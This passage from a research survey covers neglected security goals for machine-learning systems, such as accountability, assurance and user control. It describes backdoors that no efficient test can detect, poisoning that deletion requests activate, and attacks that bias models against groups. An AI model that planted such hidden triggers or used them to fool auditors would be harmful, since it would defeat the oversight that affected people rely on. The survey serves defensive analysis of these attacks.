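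This works only when the adversary lacks authorisation. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues consider a model builder that biases its own model. Their experiments concern opinions about a topic rather than treatment of a group, but a builder has the same authority in both cases. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack that exploits biases a model already has and needs no access to its training data or weights. An adversary can therefore harm one group through a model that is exactly as its developer built it. Integrity controls would detect no violation in such a model, so fairness deserves its own column.

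There is now a modest amount of research on attacks against fairness. In 2020 Mehrabi and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper on poisoning attacks against fairness, by Solans and colleagues. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) then presented a single framework for attacking both accuracy and fairness. Chan and Tong still described research on the subject as relatively scarce in 2025, but work from 2026 covers federated learning, image models and language models.

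### Reliability with and without an adversary

Models often become unreliable without anyone attacking them. A recession can make old repayment records a poor guide to new borrowers, or a payroll company can start sending monthly salaries instead of annual ones. Toreini and colleagues include both accidental failures and attacks in their definition of safety. That definition suits an engineer who has to keep the system working, but an investigator needs to know which of the two happened.

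Reliability is useful as a separate security goal mainly when an attack damages consistency. A supplier who poisons the data so that the model makes more mistakes is already attacking integrity, and an attacker who makes the service slow or intermittent is already attacking availability.

Two versions of a credit model can each judge 90% of applicants correctly and disagree about as many as 20% of them, if they make mistakes about different people. An adversary who wanted to embarrass the lender could try to make every retraining reverse many earlier decisions while accuracy stayed at 90%. Tests of accuracy and uptime would not reveal this, so the lender would need to measure consistency to detect it. The adversary would probably still have to tamper with the data or the model, so protecting integrity would help prevent the attack.

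An adversary can also exploit a model's inconsistency without tampering. Suppose a lender's model gives answers that vary at random, and an applicant it should refuse has a 10% chance of approval on each attempt. If he applies 22 times, he has about a 90% chance of being approved at least once. Barreno and colleagues would count this as an integrity violation, but it fits Stoneburner's definition poorly because the applicant altered nothing. Reliability is the most useful name for this weakness, since the lender can fix it by giving the same application the same answer every time.

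These examples are hypothetical, and reliability has the weakest record of demonstrated attacks of its own among the goals in this section. This is partly because of how attacks are labelled. Papernot and colleagues described availability attacks as making a model inconsistent or unreliable, so some relevant work is probably classified as attacks on availability.

### Deletion requests as a weapon

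User control is a person's power to correct data about them, have it deleted, or object to how an organisation uses it. It is a security goal because people should keep these powers even when someone tries to take them away. In the nurse's case, user control would let her replace the wrong salary, remove her repayment history or ask a human to review the refusal. Policy frameworks divide these powers between categories. Toreini and colleagues use a classification that puts the right to restrict processing under privacy, and opting out and human review under human control of technology. Cherdantseva and Hilton include control over personal information in privacy.

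The operator can violate it by falsely claiming to have deleted a record. An outsider can also attack the deletion process, as Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld showed in *Hard to Forget* (2022). They studied certified unlearning, in which the operator removes a record's influence with a quick approximate correction instead of retraining the model. Each correction leaves a small error. The operator keeps a running total of bounds on these errors and retrains from scratch when

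r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ > B,

where rᵢ is the bound on the error from deletion i and B is the total that the privacy guarantee allows.

The attacker contributes training records designed to leave a large error when the operator removes them, and then asks for their deletion. Suppose B, the total error allowed before retraining, is 100 and an ordinary deletion uses up 1, so the operator can process 100 requests before it has to retrain. If each of the attacker's records uses up 30, the fourth request forces a full retraining. The guarantee still holds, but the operator has to retrain far more often, which the method was meant to avoid.

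This is an attack on availability, since it uses up computation, but it also threatens user control. An operator that expects deletion requests to use a lot of computation may delay them or demand more evidence from the people who make them. The nurse would then find it harder to have her record deleted, even though nobody had targeted her.

Later researchers used deletion requests to damage the model. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who adds poisoned records to the training data, along with others that cancel their effect. The model behaves normally until the operator honours the attacker's request to delete the second set, which activates the poison. In *Unlearn and Burn* (2024), Huang, Liu and colleagues requested the deletion of data that had never been in the training set, and the resulting corrections severely reduced accuracy. Both attacks threaten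 integrity by abusing a procedure meant to give people control.

All three papers concern deletion and provide no evidence about attacks on the power to correct a record or object to a decision. A false correction filed in the nurse's name, for example, would mainly be a failure to check who sent it, and so a failure of authenticity.

### A stolen file that nobody can read

Parker's list adds possession and utility to the triad, and a stolen model file is a good test of whether they are needed. Suppose a thief copies the software firm's encrypted credit model but not the key. Confidentiality is intact because he can't read the file, and integrity and availability are intact because the firm's own copy is unchanged and still works. But the firm has lost control of the stolen copy.

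The loss matters because the thief now needs only the key, whereas an attacker previously needed both the file and the key. The firm can't protect the stolen copy by choosing a new key. The theft could therefore be described as a greater risk to confidentiality, but possession is still useful as a separate goal for models because a thief may want to use a model rather than learn what is in it. If he could run the stolen model inside a sealed processor that never showed him the weights, he could sell credit scores without reading the file.

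Utility adds less, because its loss can also be a loss of availability. If the firm loses the only key to its encrypted model, the model remains secret, unaltered and on the disk, but nobody can use it. Stoneburner's definition of availability requires that authorised users get service, so it covers this case. The loss would be separate only if availability meant that the file exists. An attacker who deletes the key attacks the availability of the key and, through it, of the model.

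On this test, possession is a useful label for copying and control, and utility mostly repeats availability. Neither reveals a large gap in research. Model extraction is already a well-known attack on possession, though researchers usually classify it under confidentiality.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An adversary can attack assurance by giving people false confidence that a system is secure, as when an operator deceives an auditor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest builder can sometimes compromise a model so that even an honest examiner has no practical way to tell it from a safe one.

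Their first construction hides a backdoor from anyone who can only send inputs to the model. The builder adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. In a credit model, the signature could sit in tiny adjustments to the numbers on an application. The model reverses its decision if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves normally. An examiner would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, a standard assumption in cryptography. An examiner who can read the code can still find the backdoor, because the signature check is visible there.

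The second construction works even when the examiner has the weights and the training data. It applies to models that transform their inputs using random numbers and then train only a final layer. The dishonest builder follows the training procedure exactly but draws the random numbers from a specially constructed distribution. These numbers look like ordinary random numbers but contain a secret pattern that lets the builder reverse the model's decision by making a small change to an input.

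"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. For every efficient test T,

|P(T passes an honest model) − P(T passes a backdoored model)|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the builder increases the size of the secret. If a test passes 95% of honest models, it also passes almost exactly 95% of backdoored ones. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial. For one kind of model, the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, and researchers have linked its difficulty to well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For another kind, a network with one hidden layer of random weights, it assumes that finding certain sparse patterns in noisy data is hard.

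Assurance can fail even when auditability does not. The builder can answer every question truthfully and hand over the whole model, and the examiner still has no grounds for confidence. The result is especially discouraging for certifying that small changes to an input won't alter a model's decision, because a model can pass every efficient test that an honestly built, robust model would pass, even though its builder can find a harmful small change for any input.

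The theorem's strongest version covers particular models with random components, and most large neural networks are trained differently. The theorem does not show that ordinary models contain such backdoors, or that every backdoor is undetectable. The tests it rules out are those that examine a finished model. If the lender required the software firm to take its random numbers from a public source and then checked the training, the firm could not substitute its own numbers without breaking the procedure.

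Backdoors in practice are often easier to counter. Das and colleagues found that two types of defence worked against the backdoors they tested, but these defences either made the models much less useful or needed a lot of computation. Luo and Shu's defences weakened their backdoor but did not completely remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that even a backdoor nobody can detect can be removed when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a nearly linear rule. Loan repayment may not follow such a pattern, so the lender could not assume that the method would work on its credit model.

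## Why do some goals attract so little attack research?

If no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor, an examiner can't say whether an attack on assurance has happened. Similarly, Auernhammer and colleagues suspected in 2019 that goals such as accountability are hard to assess because of black-box models, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they can't follow.

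Researchers may also have neglected these goals because they had no agreed way to score an attack on them, because they took their categories from the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, or because they assumed that the operator is honest. The neglect may be smaller than it looks if researchers have studied such attacks under other names. Nobody seems to have systematically asked researchers why they chose the goals they studied, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

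### Opaque models

Herpig's *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives some independent support to the black-box explanation. He argues that machine learning makes attacks harder to detect and attribute. A defender has to notice unusual behaviour, rule out developer error as the cause, and trace the behaviour to the point where the attacker interfered.

But opacity doesn't seem to have put researchers off, because most of them studied deep learning, which produces some of the most opaque models in use. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. It found that 89% considered only deep learning and 52% dealt with evasion, in which an attacker gets a trained model to misclassify an input. Researchers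 can measure evasion without understanding the model, because they only have to compare its answer with the right one.

Opacity is a poor explanation for the neglect as a whole, partly because it is also irrelevant to the simplest attacks on accountability. If an analyst uses a shared account to raise the lender's cut-off, the analyst is equally hard to identify whether the credit model is a deep network or a one-line rule. Opacity does make it harder to find which training records caused a decision, but Shan and colleagues still traced poisoned records in deep networks.

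### No common score

An evasion experiment produces a single number, the share of altered inputs that the model gets wrong, and later researchers can try to beat it. Attacks on accountability have no standard measure. Shan and colleagues counted poisoned training examples, Du and Chen counted incidents in which an innocent agent was blamed, and Chocron and colleagues counted marked sessions, so their results can't be compared directly.

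Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2019), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, gave an exact definition of accountability for protocols, which are fixed rules for what each party does. A protocol provides accountability if it can identify every party that departs from the rules in a way that causes a security violation. Künnemann and colleagues turned this definition into properties that a program can check, and used them to verify and search for attacks on several schemes, including Kroll's Accountable Algorithms protocol. The definition is harder to apply to a credit model, because the supplier, the software firm and the lender have seldom written down in full what each of them must do.

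For non-repudiation, Keita and Homan give a measure that applies to experimental results. An independent observer makes a record R of a run. An adversary later presents a record R* with a signature σ*. The scheme must ensure that

P(Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂,

where ε₁ is the probability of forging a signature and ε₂ is the probability of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero for the methods they use, so a false record passes only if someone breaks the signature scheme or the hash function. This is a clear standard, but it gives researchers little to compete over, because every sound scheme scores close to zero. The more interesting failures happen before the observer signs anything, for instance if a dishonest lab controls what the observer sees.

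Researchers have some incentive to prefer attacks that others can measure and improve on. *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, summarizes a working group's discussion at a 2022 seminar of why the field relies so heavily on standard datasets, some of them decades old. The group conjectured that a paper about a flaw in a real product earns few citations because the company fixes the flaw, and then nobody can reproduce the attack and try to outperform it. It listed four such papers, each with fewer than 60 citations in July 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 80% of the papers in their collection used standard benchmarks.

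Research on attacking fairness fits this explanation. Fairness has simple measures, such as the gap in approval rates, and popular datasets, such as COMPAS, and research on attacking it has grown since 2020. But fairness was also attracting attention for other reasons, so its convenient measures may explain only part of this growth.

A common score can also mislead. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, to get them past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had sent. This ranking didn't count people or time. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and finished after 42 days, having waited to see how their rivals did. The third-placed contestant used 608 queries but worked alone and finished in 12 days.

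Even evasion results are less comparable than they look. Some papers call an adversary "white-box" only if it knows everything about the model and its training data, while others use the term for an adversary that has never seen the training data. Evasion research grew anyway, which suggests that a rough common score is enough to attract research. Accountability lacks such a score, but any effect this had on what researchers chose to study is still conjecture.

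### Categories taken from the triad

Many security teams rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. *CVSS V4.0*, by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes two groups of impact metrics in version 4.0. One rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system, and the other rates the same losses in downstream systems. FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, allows the second group to include harm to human safety but has no metric for accountability.

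CVSS v4.0 also has six supplemental metrics, which add information without changing the score. They cover properties such as safety, recovery and how easily an attacker can automate an attack, but none concerns accountability either. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section headed "Non-Repudiation is a Part of Integrity", so FIRST considered at least one of the further goals and decided not to give it its own metric.

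Suppose one flaw lets an outsider change credit scores, and another lets an employee act without leaving a name in the log. An analyst rating the second flaw's severity can count it only as a loss of integrity, like the first. The lender's shared account would get no severity score because it is a way of using the software, not a flaw in it, so a firm that fixes problems in order of their severity scores might never get to it.

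Research and official guidance often use the same categories. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, call integrity "one of the three IT security goals" and treat interpretability and documentation as aspects of it. Apruzzese and colleagues say attackers of machine learning may want to violate integrity or availability, steal the model or extract private data.

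The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also lists what technical measures should address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

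Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how the systems functioned. It does not mention anyone who might forge, delete or dispute the records. Except for some biometric systems, the logs do not have to identify the people involved, so the lender's three analysts could share an account without violating Article 12. The Act therefore treats traceability as record-keeping, and the attacks it lists are all threats to the model's behaviour or secrets.

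These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Neither the Act nor CVSS 4.0 can have caused the gap that Auernhammer and colleagues found in 2019, because both came later. Earlier versions of CVSS rated the same three kinds of impact, so they might have contributed. But researchers have gone outside the triad when a topic interested them, as with fairness. Although the categories have persisted, nobody has shown that they affect what researchers study, and they may instead reflect what researchers were already studying.

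### The operator as victim

Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties", which treats attackers as outsiders and the operator as the party to protect. Barreno and colleagues made the same assumption about spam filters. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found that they often reason this way too. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given 14 times, was that outsiders had no access to the training data. That is a sensible reason for a lender concerned about competitors, but it doesn't help customers who are worried about what the lender itself might do.

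Researchers also depend on operators for access. The 2022 working group noted that testing a real system without the developers' consent can lead to legal trouble, and that getting consent can require months of correspondence and a confidentiality agreement. Only 20% of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed included experiments on real systems. They recommend closer collaboration with industry, and their own case studies relied on evidence from Facebook, a security company and the organisers of the phishing contest. A researcher who needs a company's permission seems less likely to study how that company could deceive its auditors. This is conjecture, because none of these works describes a company blocking such a study.

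The assumption that operators are honest is well documented, and it explains why the early taxonomies leave out operators who lie. Some researchers dropped it early, including Aïvodji and colleagues in their 2019 work on fairwashing. The assumption does less to explain why so few people studied framing, because a supplier who frames a rival also harms the operator, and a defender should want to know about it.

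### The same goals under other names

The best-supported explanation is that some of the missing research exists under other labels. Spoofing a watermark attacks authenticity, and forging a training log gives operators a way to deny what they did, but papers on these attacks seldom describe them in those terms. Künnemann and colleagues do use the word "accountability", but they presented their work at a symposium on the foundations of computer security. Apruzzese and colleagues covered four other conferences, so the work was not among the 88 papers they examined.

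Such work can appear far from the attack literature. *Attestream* (2026), a paper on provenance, describes a system for distributing streams of training data, and its security analysis covers both non-repudiation and resistance to false accusation. The provider and the recipient both sign a record of each delivery, so neither can later deny it. If a file leaks, the provider can blame a recipient only if the file matches a fingerprint whose hash that recipient signed. This is close to the countersigned receipt that would protect the credit bureau and the software firm from each other.

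*Attestream* also lists the limits of these protections. Rotating or cropping an image can defeat its fingerprint, and completely rewriting a document can defeat the document's. A recipient can also pass data to a colluding partner, and the system holds only direct counterparties to account. An attack researcher could start from this list, but might not look for it in a paper about data distribution.

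Legal scholars and philosophers have also discussed accountability. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) considered how computer crime, copyright and tort law would treat attacks such as poisoning and model stealing, and urged researchers to design systems with forensics in mind. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) used moral philosophy to examine how four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996 apply to machine learning.

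Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, has hosted researchers on accountable systems and researchers on machine learning security at separate seminars. *Towards Accountable Systems* (Eyers, Millard and colleagues) reports on a seminar that started from online tracking, smart homes and sensors in cities. The themes of the 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning were attacks, defences, theoretical foundations and explainability.

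Differences in terminology explain only part of the gap. Much of the work published under other names defines accountability or calls for it without presenting any attacks, and many of the attacks are too recent to have appeared in a 2019 review. For example, research on tracing data poisoning in deep networks seems to have begun only in 2022.

### Does the surrounding software solve the problem?

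Researchers may have been right to spend their time elsewhere. One argument is that these goals reduce to confidentiality, integrity and availability, as FIRST says of non-repudiation, although an unaltered log can still identify the wrong person as responsible. A more practical argument is that accountability belongs to the ordinary software around a model, where security specialists already know how to protect logs and keys.

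Apruzzese and colleagues' study of Facebook supports part of this argument. To post spam there, someone must get past four layers of defence, which look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, suspicious patterns of activity and, finally, forbidden content. The deep learning models that researchers usually attack are mostly in the last layer. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer blocked the post, and may get different responses to the same post. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore recommend that threat models cover every component of a system and include the costs to both attacker and defender. Of the papers they collected, 27% did not mention economics.

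Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make the economic argument more precisely. They ask when a company should build a robust model, meaning one that resists attacks but is usually less accurate. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, its error rate is

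(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + pA.

The robust model's error rate is 1 − A + z. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is worth building only if z is less than pA. With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, it must give up less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, and the cost of the extra training lowers that limit further.

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should improve the software around the model rather than the model itself, for example by digitally signing every pair of training example and label so that later changes can be detected. They reviewed eight published cases and concluded that robust models were most useful after a data theft, or when attackers could take apart a product that the company had distributed. Their estimates of how likely each attack is rest largely on their own judgment. They posted a version of the paper in June 2023, two years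 before its conference publication, so it is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

Their formula compares the company's own costs, but attacks on the further goals often harm someone else. When an employee frames a colleague, for example, the colleague bears much of the loss, and a lender that deceives a regulator benefits from the deception. Ignoring these goals could therefore make financial sense for the company even when they matter a great deal to other people.

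Someone also has to decide what signatures should prove. One participant in the survey by Grosse and colleagues reported that a partner's employees, who feared automation would replace them, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that signing labels doesn't stop a dishonest labeller. If each employee had a separate key, the signatures would at least show who had entered each label, though not whether a wrong label was sabotage or a mistake. Ordinary software can provide much of this accountability, but only if its designers treat it as a requirement.

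### How often do attackers pursue these goals?

The neglect would also be reasonable if hardly anyone attacked these goals. Reported attacks on machine learning of any kind were rare in 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

They also examined a security company's phishing detector, which had marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the researchers looked through about half of these pages until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the imitated company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping it (20). The researchers doubted that anyone had used the gradient methods common in academic papers, but they could not rule it out, because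 proving how an attacker made a page is extremely difficult.

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 of the 139 practitioners (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three were evasion and two were poisoning, and participants doubted that two of the evasion cases were intentional. Of the others, nine gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches and four described ordinary security problems. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online groups, so these shares may not hold for the whole industry. Some participants also expressed high concern about an attack the researchers had made up.

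These figures are a stronger argument against the popularity of evasion research than for neglecting accountability. If researchers had followed the incident reports, they would not have devoted half of their papers to evasion, or run 63% of their evaluations on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Evasion and attacks on accountability are both rarely reported, so rarity can't explain why evasion attracted so much more work.

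The survey was also unlikely to uncover attacks on the further goals. Grosse and colleagues asked about five real attacks taken from an earlier industry ranking, none of which targets accountability. But an open question at the start let participants name any concern, and the main groups of answers covered data, ordinary security, attacks on machine learning, organisational problems, privacy and general difficulties with models. This is modest evidence that accountability was not a leading worry, at least among people who mostly worked for the organisations running the systems.

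Incident reports can miss attacks on accountability, because a successful attack corrupts the evidence that would reveal it. If one data supplier frames another, the incident goes on record as the innocent supplier's offence. Without the reliable records of compromise that Papernot called for, a low count of recorded framings is weak evidence that framing is rare.

Deception of auditors is easier to uncover, because an investigator can compare what the auditor saw with what everyone else got. The Volkswagen and Meta cases, for example, both became public, so the claim that nobody attacks auditability is hard to defend.

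## How can the gap between attacks studied and goals threatened be measured?

To claim that researchers neglect a goal is to compare two shares: the goal's share of attack research and its share of the threats. The 2019 review sorted attacks by goal, which concerns only the first of these. For any goal, let r be the percentage of attack papers that concern it and t the percentage of threats that do. The coverage gap, in percentage points, is

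gap = t − r.

A positive gap means that a goal gets a smaller share of the research than of the threats. The ratio t/r is also useful, because the same gap can be trivial for a goal that is often threatened and large for one that rarely is. A gap of 5 percentage points gives a ratio of about 1.1 for a goal with 60% of the threats, and 6 for a goal with 6%.

Both shares depend on decisions about what to count. Anyone measuring the gap should write those decisions down before reading any papers, because they are easy to adjust later until the expected result appears.

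### Choosing the goals and the papers

Measuring the gap starts with defining each goal, because the definition determines which attacks belong under it. For example, attacks on explanation tools belong under accountability if it means explaining a model's outputs, as it did in the 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues, but most of them belong elsewhere if it means tracing acts to whoever performed them.

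The measured gap also depends on the unit of counting and the goals recorded. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, includes a dataset of attacks published since 2010 in selected conferences and journals. It counts attack records, so a paper that tests two versions of an attack in two fields contributes four records. Integrity accounts for more than 80% of the records and availability for 4%. The only other goal recorded is privacy, so the dataset can't show whether anyone attacked accountability. To measure attacks on further goals, an analyst has to include each goal as a separate category from the start.

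The choice of papers can change the result considerably. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted the attack and defence papers cited in surveys. Among 1,162 citations from 16 surveys of one kind, there were 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. In another 21 surveys, the average was 2.15. Part of the difference may come from how the paper calculated the averages, but a single corpus is a weak basis for a claim about a whole field.

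Reviewers can unintentionally exclude a goal through their choice of search terms. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) published the query used for its review of attacks on AI agents, which combined names for agents with words such as "attack", "vulnerability" and "poisoning". The review also checked the papers that these results cited and the papers that cited them. A search for goals beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability would need additional terms, such as "repudiation", "framing", "spoofing", "forging", "ownership" and "fairwashing".

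Rules about which attacks are relevant can have the same effect. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, assumes that ordinary security measures are in place and leaves out attacks through ordinary weaknesses unless they interfere with a process specific to AI. This rule is reasonable for such a guide, but it excludes cases such as an employee editing a log to blame a colleague. A count of attacks by goal that used the same rule would miss many of the attacks on accountability.

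### Coding the attacks

Each paper then needs a label for every goal that its attack threatens. It helps if the labels separate goals that the attack must violate to succeed (direct targets) from goals whose violation needs some further step (later consequences). The table below shows the resulting attack-goal matrix for five attacks, with D for a direct target and L for a later consequence.

| Attack | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Accountability | Non-repudiation | Authenticity | Auditability | Assurance |
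|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing an analyst's signing key | D | – | – | L | L | L | – | – |
| Delivering poisoned records under a rival's name | – | D | – | D | – | D | – | – |
| Forging a model's watermark | – | – | – | L | L | D | – | – |
| Sending inputs that use up computation | – | – | D | – | – | – | – | – |
| Giving an auditor false answers | – | – | – | – | – | – | D | L |

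Stealing the key violates confidentiality immediately, but it violates accountability only if the thief then acts in the analyst's name. In a full matrix, each cell would hold the number of papers rather than a letter. One paper can count under several goals, so the shares may add up to more than 100%.

Some of these labels are debatable, and a second person might code the watermark row differently. Two people should therefore code the papers independently and report how well they agree. Raw agreement is misleading for a rare goal, because two coders who both mark almost nothing will agree on almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

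κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders each mark 4 of 200 papers as concerning accountability, but only two of those papers are marked by both. They agree on 196 papers, or 98%. They would agree on about 96% by chance (0.02² + 0.98²), so kappa is only 0.49. A single kappa for all the goals could obscure this disagreement by including easy cases such as adversarial examples, so the analyst should report kappa separately for each goal.

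Piao, Li and Woods (2025) followed the usual practice in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. Two of them separately coded 100 passages from companies' policies on reporting security flaws and reached a kappa of 0.816, which they describe as strong agreement. They discussed their differences, and one of them then coded the rest.

Many recent studies use a language model as the coder, which makes large collections manageable. In *FRAME*, people checked 50 automatically extracted records and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) had a model classify each risk three times and kept the categories it chose at least twice. The model's labels matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. Repetition reduces random variation, but it does not replace a second coder, because one model may make the same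 mistake three times.

An error rate that hardly affects the count for a common goal can badly distort the count for a rare one. If 4 of 200 papers concern accountability and the model wrongly assigns that goal to 3% of the other 196, it adds about six papers. More than half of the papers listed under accountability would then not belong there, even if the model missed none of the real ones. People should check every paper the model assigns to a rare goal, along with a sample of those it rejected.

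### Finding the threats part by part

Measuring the gap also requires separate evidence of which goals are threatened. One source is threat modelling, in which an analyst lists who can reach each part of a system and asks how each of them could violate each goal. The lender's system has five parts (the training data, the model, the inputs, the outputs and the records), so the eight goals in the table above give 40 combinations to consider.

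*Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* shows how to do most of this. It lists a system's assets and who may supply each one in different situations, then derives the possible attackers from those lists. A bank that buys a ready-made model, for example, has to consider the seller as a possible attacker, while a bank that trains its own does not. However, the survey sorts the resulting damage only by confidentiality, integrity and availability.

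*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) has the same limitation. Its questions for a company include whether it kept suitable audit logs in case someone challenges a decision. This question is about accountability, but the framework converts its assessments into scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A lender with poor logs could see a lower score without learning that the problem was accountability.

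The main advantage of threat modelling here is that it can reveal attacks nobody has reported. It is a poor source of percentages, because the number of threats depends on how finely the analyst divides them. For example, listing the insertion, deletion and alteration of log entries separately turns one threat to accountability into three. The list also depends on the analyst's assumptions, and an analyst who trusts the operator won't include attacks by the operator. Threat models are therefore best for deciding which cells of the matrix could contain an attack, while estimates of how often attacks happen require records of real events.

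### What incident databases leave out

Two of the best-known public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares how they define an incident. The database covers any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The monitor covers events in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of a specified set of harms, and it separately lists hazards that could plausibly cause an incident. Neither definition requires an attacker, so an analyst first has to pick out the incidents in which someone tried to break a security goal.

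That selection can introduce its own bias. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) searched the AI Incident Database with keywords such as "attack", which suited its purpose of finding known kinds of attack. But a journalist who covers a supplier wrongly blamed for bad data may write about a dispute, a lawsuit or a mistake, and never use the word "attack".

According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the OECD monitor and two other incident databases also lack explicit fields for how an agent failed, although they record details such as the type of harm. A coder would often have to infer the security goal from news reports. One of those databases, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, relabels records from the AI Incident Database, so adding their totals would count the same events twice.

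News coverage determines much of what enters the incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that the databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Piao and colleagues add that technical security problems may go unreported because a company fixes them quietly or because nobody detects the attacker. Undetected attackers are especially important for accountability, since a successful attack on it can hide the culprit or put the wrong one on record.

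*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* suggests treating the number of recorded incidents as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This reasoning doesn't extend to shares, because accountability's recorded share is too low if databases miss a larger proportion of attacks on it than on other goals, and too high if they miss a smaller one. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that incident databases can't measure risk without data on how common the systems are and how often people report their failures. Hardly anyone has such data for accountability.

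### MITRE ATLAS as evidence

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. ATLAS focuses more on security than a general incident database does, so a coder classifying its cases has less to infer. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 33 case studies in version 5.0.0, and EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, reports 57 in a more recent version. MITRE now releases updates monthly, so anyone who counts the cases should state which version they used.

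ATLAS gives each technique one of three levels of maturity. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones have worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" ones have appeared in a real attack. Only the last level is evidence of what attackers do. Using the whole catalogue to measure threats would count published research both as attacks studied and as evidence of threats, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

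*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. The list suits the paper's purpose of describing as many threats as possible. Using it to measure t would be circular, though, because nearly 60% of the threats came from the literature whose coverage the analyst wants to test.

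Even the real attacks in ATLAS are a selection. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from a company that sells security products, notes that ATLAS relies on documented attacks rather than future scenarios and finds its coverage incomplete for systems that coordinate agents. MITRE invites outsiders to propose case studies, which adds useful material but favours organisations that are willing to describe how someone attacked them, and a lender that deceived its regulator is unlikely to submit its own case.

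### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst collects 200 papers on attacks against machine learning and finds that 4 concern accountability, so r is 2%. Among 50 incidents that involved an attacker, 6 concern accountability, so t is 12%. The coverage gap is 10 percentage points, and the ratio of t to r is 6.

These counts are small, so the analyst should report the uncertainty. A method that suits small percentages, the Wilson interval, gives 95% intervals of about 0.8% to 5.0% for the papers and 5.6% to 23.8% for the incidents. The ratio is much less certain than either percentage suggests. A standard approximation for its 95% interval multiplies and divides it by

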